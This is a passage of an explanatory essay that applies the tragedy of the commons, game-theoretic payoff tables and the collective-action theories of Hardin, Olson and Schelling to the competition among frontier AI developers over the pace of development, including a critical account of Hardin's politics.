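# The tragedy of the commons, collective-action theory and the AI race

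## The problem and the concepts it rests on

The tragedy of the commons is the idea that people who share a resource will ruin it when each gains by taking more, even though all of them would do better if all held back. Collective-action theory covers the wider set of situations in which the members of a group want the same outcome but each has a reason to leave the effort or sacrifice to the others. Economists and political scientists developed both ideas by studying pastures, fisheries, trade unions and cartels. Writers on AI risk have since applied them to the AI race, the competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, in which being careful may slow a competitor down.

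Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause for a time if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) as supporters of a slowdown, though they differ on how to bring one about. Each company may be willing to slow down if the others do. Whether they are in a trap depends on what they share and on what each would gain by not slowing down with the others. The concepts used to describe both are much older than the AI industry.

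### Four types of good

Economists sort goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: street lighting |

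The same good can change category. A free road is a public good at four in the morning, when one more car affects no one, but a common-pool resource at half past eight, when each car slows the rest.

The two types in the bottom row cause different problems. A public good tends to be undersupplied. Everyone on the street benefits from the lamps whether or not they paid, so each household is tempted to be a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit without bearing a share of its cost. With a common-pool resource, people are liable to take too much. Suppose ten boats work one fishery, and each extra tonne earns the boat that lands it $1,000 but cuts the value of the fleet's future catch by $3,000. The boat's owner bears only a tenth of that damage, $300, and comes out $700 ahead. All ten owners have the same incentive, but if they all act on it, each earns $1,000, bears $3,000 of damage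 from the ten extra tonnes, and ends up $2,000 worse off than if nobody had taken any extra.

### Open access and common property

People use the word "commons" for two different arrangements. Under open access, anyone may use the resource and there are no rules, as in a stretch of ocean that no treaty covers. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, excludes outsiders and regulates its own members. For example, a village might allow each household to send six cows to the mountain meadow between June and September, and bar everyone else from grazing animals there.

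Grass is a common-pool resource because it is physically hard to fence off and grazing depletes it. "Open access" and "common property" describe who may use the grass and on what terms. Those rules can change while the grass remains a common-pool resource.

Much of the later dispute is about whether sharing itself ruins a resource or whether the cause is a lack of rules. The biologist Garrett Hardin, in his 1968 essay, imagined a pasture open to all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had made rules for their shared pastures and maintained them for generations. If sharing itself leads to ruin, somebody has to divide the pasture up or put a government in charge of it, but if the cause is a lack of rules, the users may be able to write their own.

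Frontier AI development looks closer to open access, at least to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who wrote that the world lacks the tools to set a deliberate pace. Entry takes enormous sums and scarce chips, but these barriers to entry are not a rule about how fast existing developers may go.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same logic is easier to show in a table with two players than with ten boats. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

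| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast gets A more either way, so it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that does better than any alternative whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both are fast and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had been careful.

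Both companies being fast is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. If one company switched to careful on its own, its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Both being careful is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by speeding up. Both can end up fast without either being malicious or mistaken. A promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

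Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the AI companies, and some of what the companies write fits. Anthropic writes that whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. This is the temptation that the payoff of 5 represents. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster rivals. Losing out in this way corresponds to the payoff of 0.

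Still, the fit depends on the order of four numbers that nobody has measured.

### Small changes to the table

Changing one payoff in the same way for both companies can produce a different problem. The table below shows one company's payoffs and leaves out equilibria in which the companies choose at random.

| Game | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast | Nash equilibria |
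|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Both fast |
| Stag hunt | 4 | **3** | 0 | 2 | Both careful, or both fast |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | **−1** | One careful and one fast |
| Deadlock | **1** | 5 | 0 | 2 | Both fast |

In the **stag hunt**, racing alone brings 3 instead of 5, so a company does best by being careful if the other is careful. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A and being fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to be careful can end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful.

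Public statements can affect the outcome of such a game. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge would change nothing unless it led to an agreement backed by some penalty.

The penalty need not be huge. In the original table, fining a company between 1 and 2 points for being fast turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine above 2 makes care the dominant strategy. The fine could come from the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.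 If he is right about the size of the effect, it pushes the payoffs in this direction.

**Chicken** is named after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If two companies both race at full speed, the outcome is worse for each than losing. Each would rather yield than collide, but would much prefer that the other yield. A company can gain by appearing unable to stop, but the risk is that both try this. In the equilibrium where each company chooses at random, each is careful half the time, so they collide a quarter of the time.

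The prisoner's dilemma may not fit the AI race if an unrestrained race would probably end in catastrophe. The dilemma assumes that two racing companies each do better than a careful company that loses to a racing one, which is hard to reconcile with a catastrophe for everyone. If it would also be a disaster for only one company to race, there is no dilemma, because each company should be careful whatever the other does. A company that races anyway must disagree about the risk.

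In a **deadlock**, both companies prefer the race to joint restraint. From outside, it looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma because both companies race. The difference shows only when somebody offers an agreement that all sides could check, which players in a deadlock would turn down but those in a prisoner's dilemma would sign.

The right payoff table depends on what the companies would want if everyone joined, and that depends on whether being "careful" means stopping or slowing down. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Universal participation would remove the first reason but not the other two. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him to say outright whether he would want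 an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If that is correct, Amodei is like a player in a deadlock when the choice is a full stop, but he could still be like a player in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt when the choice is a slower pace, which he does want.

The two sides may also have different payoffs. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a freeze would give the market to whoever has the strongest model when it starts. A leading company might rate joint restraint a 4, while a company in his institute's position might rate it a 1.

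### The AI race and what it might use up

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as leading competitors. Meta also builds frontier models. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

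Developers train a large model, test it, release it and begin on the next. Taking more care mostly means taking more time, through longer testing, more security work or a later start to the next training run. Amodei put off his company's next run, and the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as calling a six-week delay very substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Being ahead brings customers and investment. It may also help a company move faster, because models now help to build their successors. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If the models' contribution keeps growing, a small lead could widen.

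States are racing too, and their race and the one between companies affect each other. According to Axios, American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A company might therefore be in a stag hunt with its domestic rivals while its government is in a prisoner's dilemma, or a deadlock, with a foreign government.

If the AI race is a commons, it must have a shared resource that companies can use up, as herders use up the grass in a pasture. One candidate is the *margin of safety*, the distance between what AI systems can do and what people can reliably control. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that margins for error will shrink under international competition. Another is *time to prepare*. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before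 models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and a company that speeds up may bring that date forward for everybody. A third is *public trust*, since an accident at one company could turn voters and lawmakers against all of them.

These concepts also apply to safety research, which belongs in a different cell of the first table. Once a company publishes a method for making models safer, its competitors can use the method without limiting the company's own use of it. The method is therefore a public good, and the worry is that too few companies will pay for such research.

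Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these descriptions fits. An argument like Hardin's can show that a trap is possible and what assumptions it requires, but not that those assumptions hold in a given case. Formal models of AI races show how the outcome changes with the number of racers or the size of the risk, though their results depend on the payoffs the modeller chose. Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems record what real groups did over decades, often with their livelihoods at stake, but frontier AI developers differ greatly from those groups. Experiments let researchers change one rule at a time and observe the effect, usually with small sums of money and over an hour or two. The written record of the AI risk debate can establish who took account of Ostrom's work, but not whether her findings apply to AI. The developers' conduct is the most direct evidence,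 especially where they gave something up to be cautious, but there are few cases so far and many of the facts come from the companies themselves.

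## Hardin's 1968 essay: argument, revisions and politics

Garrett Hardin meant his essay to be about population growth, and the pasture example that made it famous fills only a few paragraphs. He first gave it as a speech when he retired as president of the Pacific division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that he had started from Adam Smith's idea that self-interested decisions add up to the best result for everyone, and that after six revisions he was still finding fault with his conclusions. He then found that he agreed more with William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who had lectured in 1833 on what happens to open pastures. Hardin added last the remedy people remember from the essay, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", after reading the draft to family and friends on the way to the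 meeting.

### The argument in order

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) opens with the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two scientists who had advised American presidents, had concluded that both sides kept gaining military power while losing security, and that looking to science and technology alone for a solution would make matters worse. Hardin takes from them the idea of a problem with "no technical solution", one that no advance in the natural sciences will solve unless people also change their values. His own example is noughts and crosses, in which a player can't be sure of beating an opponent who understands the game without hitting them over the head or cheating in some other way.

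Hardin borrows a phrase from Wiesner and York's discussion of the arms race, then drops the subject without analysing it, writing that he is not concerned with whether they were right. This may frustrate readers who come to the essay because of the AI race, which is much more like two powers making each other less safe by what they build than like cattle grazing on a common pasture.

Hardin analyses population. He argues that in a finite world the number of people must eventually stop growing, and that the largest possible population would be miserable, with just enough food to stay alive and no energy left for work, sport or music. He concludes that the best population is smaller than the maximum. Someone who trusts Smith's "invisible hand" might expect people to reach it if each family decides for itself how many children to have. Hardin uses Lloyd's pasture to show why they might not.

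Hardin imagines herdsmen who share a pasture open to all. The arrangement works for centuries because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle well below what the land can support. Once society becomes stable, each herdsman asks what he would gain from adding one more animal. Like the boat owners in the first section, he takes the whole gain, which Hardin counts as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the total damage, which Hardin counts as −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin calls this a tragedy in the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's sense, in which the essence of tragedy is the "remorseless working of things" rather than unhappiness.

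Hardin sees the same logic in ranchers who press the government to allow more cattle on public land, in the overfishing of the oceans and in the crowding of Yosemite. The remedies he lists for the national parks include selling them, auctioning entry, holding a lottery and making people queue. He finds all of these objectionable, but thinks people must pick one or lose the parks.

Pollution reverses the problem, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner pays the full cost of cleaning up waste but bears only a share of the harm from dumping it. Private property can save a pasture, Hardin writes, but nobody can easily fence air or water, so protecting them requires laws or taxes that make dumping more expensive than treatment. He concludes that whether an act is morally wrong depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman who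 killed a bison for its tongue did little harm when there were millions of bison, but the same act would appal people if only a few thousand were left.

Hardin uses the welfare state to extend his argument from cattle to children. If the children of improvident parents starved, he says, the public would have no interest in family size. Because a welfare state feeds them, parents pass part of the burden to everybody else, as the herdsman does. He therefore rejects a 1967 statement by some thirty members of the United Nations that left any decision about family size to the family alone.

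Hardin also doesn't think appeals to conscience will work. Some people will respond by having fewer children, and the children of those who don't will make up more of the next generation. If children take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, society ends up breeding conscience out. He thinks the argument holds for any commons. It applies fairly well to companies when restraint puts them at a disadvantage, but restraint can also be an advantage if Amodei is right that recruits favour responsible employers.

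That leaves coercion, a word Hardin insists on using even for parking meters and taxes, as well as for laws against bank robbery. He recommends only coercion that a majority of the people affected have agreed to. It need not be perfectly just, because he regards injustice as better than ruin, and he points out that doing nothing is also a choice that can do harm. He concludes that people must give up the freedom to breed "and that very soon", but he doesn't name a specific measure or say who would enforce it.

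The political scientist Beryl Crowe soon attacked this last step in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* (1969), arguing that Hardin had handed the problem from science to politics without asking whether politics could solve it. Hardin's solution depended on people agreeing on how to weigh competing values, the state being able to enforce what they agreed, and administrators continuing to protect the commons afterwards. Crowe doubted all three. Hardin had admitted that officials are liable to corruption and called for ways to keep them honest, but he had not suggested any. Crowe described a familiar cycle in which public outcry creates an agency, the public loses interest, and the industry gradually turns the agency to its own purposes, until the agency recruits its leaders from the companies it regulates. An agency that set the pace of AI development would face this difficulty early, because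 most people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

### Where the herd stops growing

Hardin treats the herdsman's gain from another animal as nearly +1 however many are already grazing, so the herdsman keeps adding animals "without limit". But an animal added to a crowded pasture will be thin, so the gain from it is smaller. Lloyd had recognized this in 1833, when he wrote that a common has a "point of saturation" just as an enclosed field does, though at a different number of animals.

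Economists had worked out where overuse stops before Hardin wrote. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the seas yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of catching the fish. The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff explains in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (2021) that boats keep joining an open fishery as long as the average catch is worth more than it costs to land, and that the surplus is gone by the time they stop. Hardin neglected Gordon's paper and the rest of the modern economics on such problems, as Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*.

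A short calculation shows how the outcome changes as the number of herders rises from one owner to an unlimited crowd. Let *X* be the number of animals on the pasture, and suppose each brings a profit of *A* − *bX* after the cost of keeping it, so profit per animal falls linearly as the herd grows. The whole pasture then earns *X*(*A* − *bX*). A single owner would maximize this by keeping *X* = *A*/2*b* animals, and would earn *A*²/4*b*.

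Now let *n* herders each choose their own number of animals, *x*, taking the others' herds as given. One more animal brings its owner *A* − *bX*, but it also lowers the profit on each of the owner's existing animals by *b*, which costs the owner *bx*. The herder ignores the loss to everyone else's animals and stops when the gain equals the private loss:

*A* − *bX* = *bx*

The herders are all alike, so *X* = *nx*, and therefore *x* = *A*/(*b*(*n* + 1)). The profit per animal is *A*/(*n* + 1), and together the herders earn *nA*²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²). Dividing that by the single owner's *A*²/4*b* gives the share of the greatest possible profit that survives:

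4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

Suppose the first animal would bring a profit of $120, and every thousand animals on the pasture lower the profit on each by $1.

| Herders | Animals on the pasture | Profit per animal | Total profit | Share of the greatest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | $60 | $3,600,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 80,000 | $40 | $3,200,000 | 89% |
| 5 | 100,000 | $20 | $2,000,000 | 56% |
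| 10 | 109,091 | $10.91 | $1,190,083 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 119,880 | $0.12 | $14,371 | 0.4% |

An example with two herders shows why they overshoot. If they began with the best total herd, 30,000 animals each, an extra cow would bring in $60 but take $30 off the value of its owner's herd and $30 off the neighbour's. The combined gain would be zero, but the cow's owner would be $30 better off. Both therefore keep adding animals until they have 40,000 each, when another would cost its owner as much as it brought in.

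The outcome depends heavily on how many people share the pasture. Two herders lose 11% of the profit they could have made, while a thousand lose nearly all of it. Even with a thousand, the herd stays just short of double the most profitable size, but the herders earn barely more than their costs. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen are not wealthy although the sea is so rich.

Hardin's calculation doesn't show whether the grass also dies. That depends on how the resource recovers, and the calculation treats the pasture as the same every year, however many animals grazed it the year before. If a herd nearly twice the best size kills the roots, or if fishing boats take too many of the fish that would have bred, this year's overuse shrinks next year's supply and physical ruin becomes possible. Karpoff names the North Atlantic cod, Alaska king crab and Peruvian anchovy among the fisheries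 that crashed.

The formula assumes a straight-line decline, which may not hold for AI. Under that assumption, the five frontier developers named earlier would keep 56% of whatever they share, a serious loss but well short of ruin. The margin of safety might shrink a little with each careless release, or it might hold until the developers pass some level of capability and then fail all at once. With such a sharp threshold, five developers, or even one, could lose everything. The formula also assumes that developers choose once, without talking to each other or responding to what the others did before.

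A remedy that seems adequate for the grass may seem inadequate once lost profit is also counted. Karpoff points out that if a government limits the number of animals, as Hardin might have wanted, the grass may recover but herders may still waste effort getting their animals to the best of it first. A cap on the size of training runs could have a similar effect if companies then competed harder on something the cap didn't cover.

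Karpoff's example is the 200-mile fishing zone that the United States set up in 1976. Its advocates expected American stocks to recover once foreign fleets were gone, but overfishing continued because most of the fisheries were still open to any American boat. He blames policymakers who had read Hardin but not Gordon. That is a bit unfair to Hardin, who later made much the same criticism. Hardin writes in his encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons* that such zones only restricted the commons to individual nations, and that limits on fishing days or total catch drive fishermen to overinvest in boats and equipment.

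### English commons and the word "unmanaged"

Historians objected to Hardin's account of the pasture. In *No Tragedy on the Commons*, Buck (1985), whom other scholars often cite as Cox, writes that the common grazing lands of medieval England were open only to people who had inherited or received the right to use them, and that those people had to follow rules. Buck judges that the system succeeded in its time, and attributes its decline to widespread abuse of the rules, land reform and the industrial revolution. The abuse gives Hardin some support, since it suggests that users will overgraze when they can get away with it. But breaking rules is a different problem from having none, and it calls for better enforcement more than a new system of ownership.

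The resource economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) had already complained that their colleagues used "common property" to mean a resource open to anyone, when institutions based on common property had managed natural resources usefully since prehistory. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, found a surprising number of cases in which users had restricted access to a resource and made their own rules for keeping it productive. Ostrom's field studies, published the same year, are the best-known work of this kind.

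According to the World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy*, Hardin told New Scientist in October 1988 that he should have called the essay "The tragedy of the unmanaged commons". He used that title for a book chapter in 1991 and a short article in 1994. In 1998, judging by what his critics had written, he called omitting "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" in his paper. He said that he and Lloyd had been describing only commons where people feel free to help themselves.

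Hardin concedes more in the encyclopedia entry. He accepts that stinting, which limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals, protected some English commons from ruin. He allows that even an unmanaged commons can work where nothing is scarce, as with game on the American frontier. He also writes that among the Hutterites, a religious community in the northwestern United States whose members share their goods, shame is enough to make everyone contribute in groups below about 150 people, but stops working above that number. He does not present this as a change in his view, but in 1968 he had dismissed appeals to conscience altogether.

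Hardin kept the rest of his argument. He still held that an unmanaged commons inevitably ends in ruin, and in 1998 he still named population growth as the underlying reason people have to surrender freedoms. He wrote that managed commons amount to either socialism or private enterprise, and that either may work or fail depending on the details. That left little room for what the historians had found, since a village that limits its own members' cattle is not obviously either one.

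The World Socialist Movement goes too far in concluding that the theory has lost its relevance because most commons are managed. The high seas had few effective rules for a long time, and factories discharged waste into the air for generations before anyone stopped them. The corrected argument still applies to cases like these, and to frontier AI developers until they adopt a common rule about the pace of development and keep to it.

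### Population, lifeboats and immigration

Hardin's politics are evident in the parts of the 1968 essay that follow the pasture example. He asks what a welfare state should do about "the family, the religion, the race, or the class" that has many children in order to increase its own power. He names no race, but he is imagining groups that compete through their birth rates. On inheritance, he writes that if people are to inherit unequally, a just system would leave more to those who are "biologically more fit" to hold property and power. He accepts ordinary inheritance only because nobody has come up with anything better.

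Six years later, in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), Hardin applied the commons to foreign aid and immigration. He compares each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 10 more, while 100 others swim outside and ask to be let in. Taking all 100 would sink the boat, and taking 10 would use up its margin of safety and require choosing which 10. He argues for letting nobody in. In his view, an international food bank would be a commons because countries that planned badly could draw on it at the expense of those that planned well. He thought that moving food to people through aid, or people to food through immigration, would spread environmental damage. Frischmann and colleagues quote a companion version of the essay, in which Hardin blames "Christian-Marxist" idealism for an ethic of sharing that ends in the tragedy of the commons.

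In 1968 Hardin accepted only coercion that a majority of those affected had agreed to. The people in the water are affected more than anyone, but they have no say. His 1974 recommendation therefore seems to fail his own earlier condition, unless only the people in the boat count.

In 1994 Hardin and 51 others signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement in the Wall Street Journal that discussed average differences in IQ between racial and ethnic groups. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, lists him as a white nationalist, and its profile quotes him calling the idea of a multiethnic society a disaster. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger brought Hardin's views to a wider audience with *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons* (2019) in Scientific American. He called Hardin a racist, a eugenicist, a nativist and an Islamophobe, and argued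 that he was also wrong about the commons.

Many people who used the idea seem to have ignored all this. Frischmann and colleagues describe how economists came to cite Hardin in passing, crediting him with an apt phrase for something they already knew, while his call for compulsory population control received less and less attention.

### Whether the model needs the politics

Hardin chose the pasture to lead to a conclusion he already held. The herdsmen in it cannot talk, make rules or punish one another, so the only ways out are to divide the land or bring in an outside authority. A reader who accepts this picture is close to accepting that people cannot be trusted to decide how many children to have. Karpoff, who is not concerned with Hardin's views on race, makes a related criticism: Hardin blamed individual freedom in a world of limited capacity, when he should have blamed the lack of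 exclusive rights to the resource. Someone who believes the problem is freedom will look for freedoms to take away, and Karpoff thinks Hardin's influence helps to explain America's long preference for detailed environmental regulation.

However, Gordon had explained the waste of an open fishery 14 years earlier, without Hardin's case for population control. The derivation above contains no assumption about births, races or borders. People with very different politics have also used the argument. *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls Hardin's essay one of the most powerful metaphors for environmental problems and sets politics against private property in its subtitle. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) states more neutrally that the tragedy follows if one assumes narrow self-interest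 and one-time interactions.

Hardin's herdsmen would overgraze even if the essay never mentioned population. His case for controlling births, however, rests mainly on the pasture model, which supports it only weakly. Karpoff cites an objection from Tierney (2009) that parents are unlike cattle owners, because they do not profit from each addition and have to feed, house and educate their children. Hardin himself had said that the public would have no interest in family size if families bore the whole cost. His conclusion therefore depends on how much of the cost of a child falls on other people, and on whether the child later contributes something in return. He offers no figures for either. His lifeboat argument also assumes a fixed number of seats, but a country's capacity to support people changes with its farming, technology and trade.

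The critics have a stronger case when they object that Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other. Frischmann and colleagues note that Hardin excluded by assumption the possibility that people might communicate and find ways to cooperate. His algebra is correct given that assumption but doesn't justify it, and Hardin offers hardly any justification beyond his low opinion of conscience. A person can reject everything he wrote about race and immigration and still adopt his picture of people who share a resource without ever speaking to each other. This could easily have happened to readers who met the idea second-hand, as many in AI risk did through Alexander's essay.

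## Olson and Schelling: group size, thresholds and private motives

Hardin's herdsmen are all alike, and none of them gains enough from a healthy pasture to protect it alone. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, published three years before Hardin's essay, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) worked out when one member of a group would gain enough to act alone. He concluded that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not act for their common benefit unless someone forces them to or rewards them individually, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it. This contradicted a common assumption in the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Workers may all want higher wages, for example, and still free-ride on the union that wins them.

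### When one member pays for everybody

Let *V* be a group's total gain from a shared good, *C* the total cost of supplying it, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member gains by paying for the good alone if *FV* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*F* > *C*/*V*

Olson gives the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose a lobbyist charges $1,600 a day. The first day's work saves the owners $10,000 in total, and each further day saves $1,000 less than the day before. One owner holds 30% of the property and fourteen others hold 5% each.

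The large owner saves $3,000 from the first day, $2,700 from the second and so on, down to $1,800 from the fifth. A sixth day would save this owner only $1,500, less than the fee, so the owner hires the lobbyist for five days. That costs $8,000 and saves the group $40,000, so *C*/*V* is 20%, below the large owner's 30% share. The large owner pays the full cost and is still $4,000 better off.

The group gets less lobbying than it should. A ninth day would save the owners $2,000 in total for a fee of $1,600, but nobody pays for it. The small owners pay nothing, because even the first day would save each of them only $500, and each already saves $2,000 from the lobbying the large owner pays for. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large owner can't easily threaten to stop paying, since it would lose the most. Olson thought the same logic could help explain why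 large countries seemed to carry more than their share of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

If twenty owners held 5% each, none of them would hire the lobbyist even for a day, although the rebate would be worth just as much to the group as a whole. Unequal shares help a group act, but at the expense of its largest member.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls the property owners a *privileged* group, one in which at least one member would gain from supplying the good even if that member paid the full cost. An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough that each member notices whether another is contributing. If one stops paying, the burden on the rest goes up and they may stop too, so each has a reason to keep paying. Olson thought theory alone could not settle whether such a group would succeed, but could show that it would need some agreement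 or coordination. A *latent* group is so large that nobody is noticeably worse off when one member does nothing, so no member has a reason to contribute.

Latent groups can still act if they have *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Olson concluded that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. He thought that large lobbying organisations get their members through their other activities, and that the lobbying is a by-product. For example, a farmers' association might sell cheap insurance only to members and spend part of the income on lobbying.

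Some of Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups is rather weak. He cites a study by John James of a large bank, in which the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average and those that did not had 14. But the bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when you expect action and larger when you want opinions. If the bank chose the sizes for that reason, the figures don't show that being small made the groups act.

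Competing companies that hold back output to raise the price face a further difficulty, because a company that stays out can sell more at the higher price, taking sales from the others. Unless its costs rise steeply as it expands, it can take the whole benefit for itself. A cartel therefore often needs every company to join, which lets each one hold out for better terms. Olson calls the cartel's high price an *exclusive* good. He calls a rebate for property owners an *inclusive* good, because one more beneficiary takes nothing away from the rest. The same companies may seek both kinds of good, since they can compete for customers while lobbying together for a tax cut.

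### Larger groups sometimes do better

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". But researchers found that in the 1960s, American universities with more students had more demonstrations, and cities with larger Black populations were more likely to have riots. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, explain this mismatch by distinguishing shared goods that take more resources to provide when more people share them from those that don't.

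Olson is right that larger groups are less likely to provide a shared good if each member's share of it shrinks as the group grows. In one example, a university department lets everyone use any computer terminal that a member buys. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten, but only a hundredth in a department of a hundred. It is therefore worth buying only for someone who values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one.

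Many shared goods cost the same however many people benefit. Suppose one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay for a network connection that serves a whole site. The chance that a site with *n* users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% with ten users, 63% with a hundred, and almost 100% with a thousand.

A larger group may even need fewer contributors. If a program costs $125 and every user would give $5, 25 users must contribute. If the amount people would give varies around the same average, the most willing can cover more of the cost. With the spread Oliver and Marwell chose, 20 contributors are enough in a group of 100, and 16 in a group of 10,000.

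The effect of group size also depends on how quickly contributing becomes harder. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) describes John Chamberlin's 1974 argument that Olson's result holds only for goods that members must divide. Esteban and Ray went further by modelling groups that compete for a prize. Suppose that when a member doubles their hours, the next hour becomes twice as burdensome because they have less free time left. If the group doubles in size and has to split the prize, each member's share and hours both halve, so the group's total hours stay the same. If the burden rises any faster, or if part of the prize doesn't need dividing, the larger group puts in more effort and is more likely to win. This fits the maxim "divide and conquer", which assumes that splitting a group weakens it.

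However, Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, recovered part of Olson's claim by adding a small fixed cost of participating. Large groups then fail to supply a good if one member's use of it sufficiently reduces what is left for the others.

These results have different implications for AI safety methods and for slowing AI development. A published safety method costs its inventor the same whether five companies use it or fifty, so one is more likely to be produced when there are more developers. The cost of a slowdown rises with each developer that has to slow down. Oliver and Marwell draw a similar contrast for pollution, where the cost of cleaning up grows with the number of polluters but the cost of campaigning for a law does not.

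### Hockey helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Olson had thanked as his most helpful critic, began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) by asking why hockey players went without helmets. After a hockey stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the brain, Newsweek reported that players still avoided helmets out of vanity, fear of ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Don Awrey said that after seeing Green he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling notes that he didn't, as anyone who watched the team on television knew.

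Schelling returned to the puzzle in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves always skated without helmets, yet they almost always voted for a rule requiring them when the ballot was secret.

The kind of rule the players need depends on why they don't wear helmets. Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 6 points to a player. A player who is the only one wearing a helmet loses 10 points to ridicule, but this loss shrinks by a point for each other player who wears one. Nobody wants to go first, but once five others wear helmets, each player would rather wear one too. The league could require helmets for a season and then drop the rule, and the players would keep wearing them.

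Now suppose that ridicule doesn't matter, but playing without a helmet gives an edge worth 10 points over those who wear one. If no one wears a helmet, the edges cancel out and each player gets 0, while if everyone wears one, each gets 6. Whatever the others do, a player is 4 points better off without a helmet, so the league would have to keep the helmet rule and enforce it. The players' explanations include both ridicule and disadvantage, so we can't tell from their support for a rule whether it could later be dropped.

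### The smallest coalition that gains

Schelling draws choices like these as two lines on a graph, one for people who cooperate and one for people who don't. The horizontal axis shows how many people cooperate, and the height of each line shows what a person gets. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, both lines rise to the right because everyone benefits when others cooperate, but the line for those who don't cooperate is always higher.

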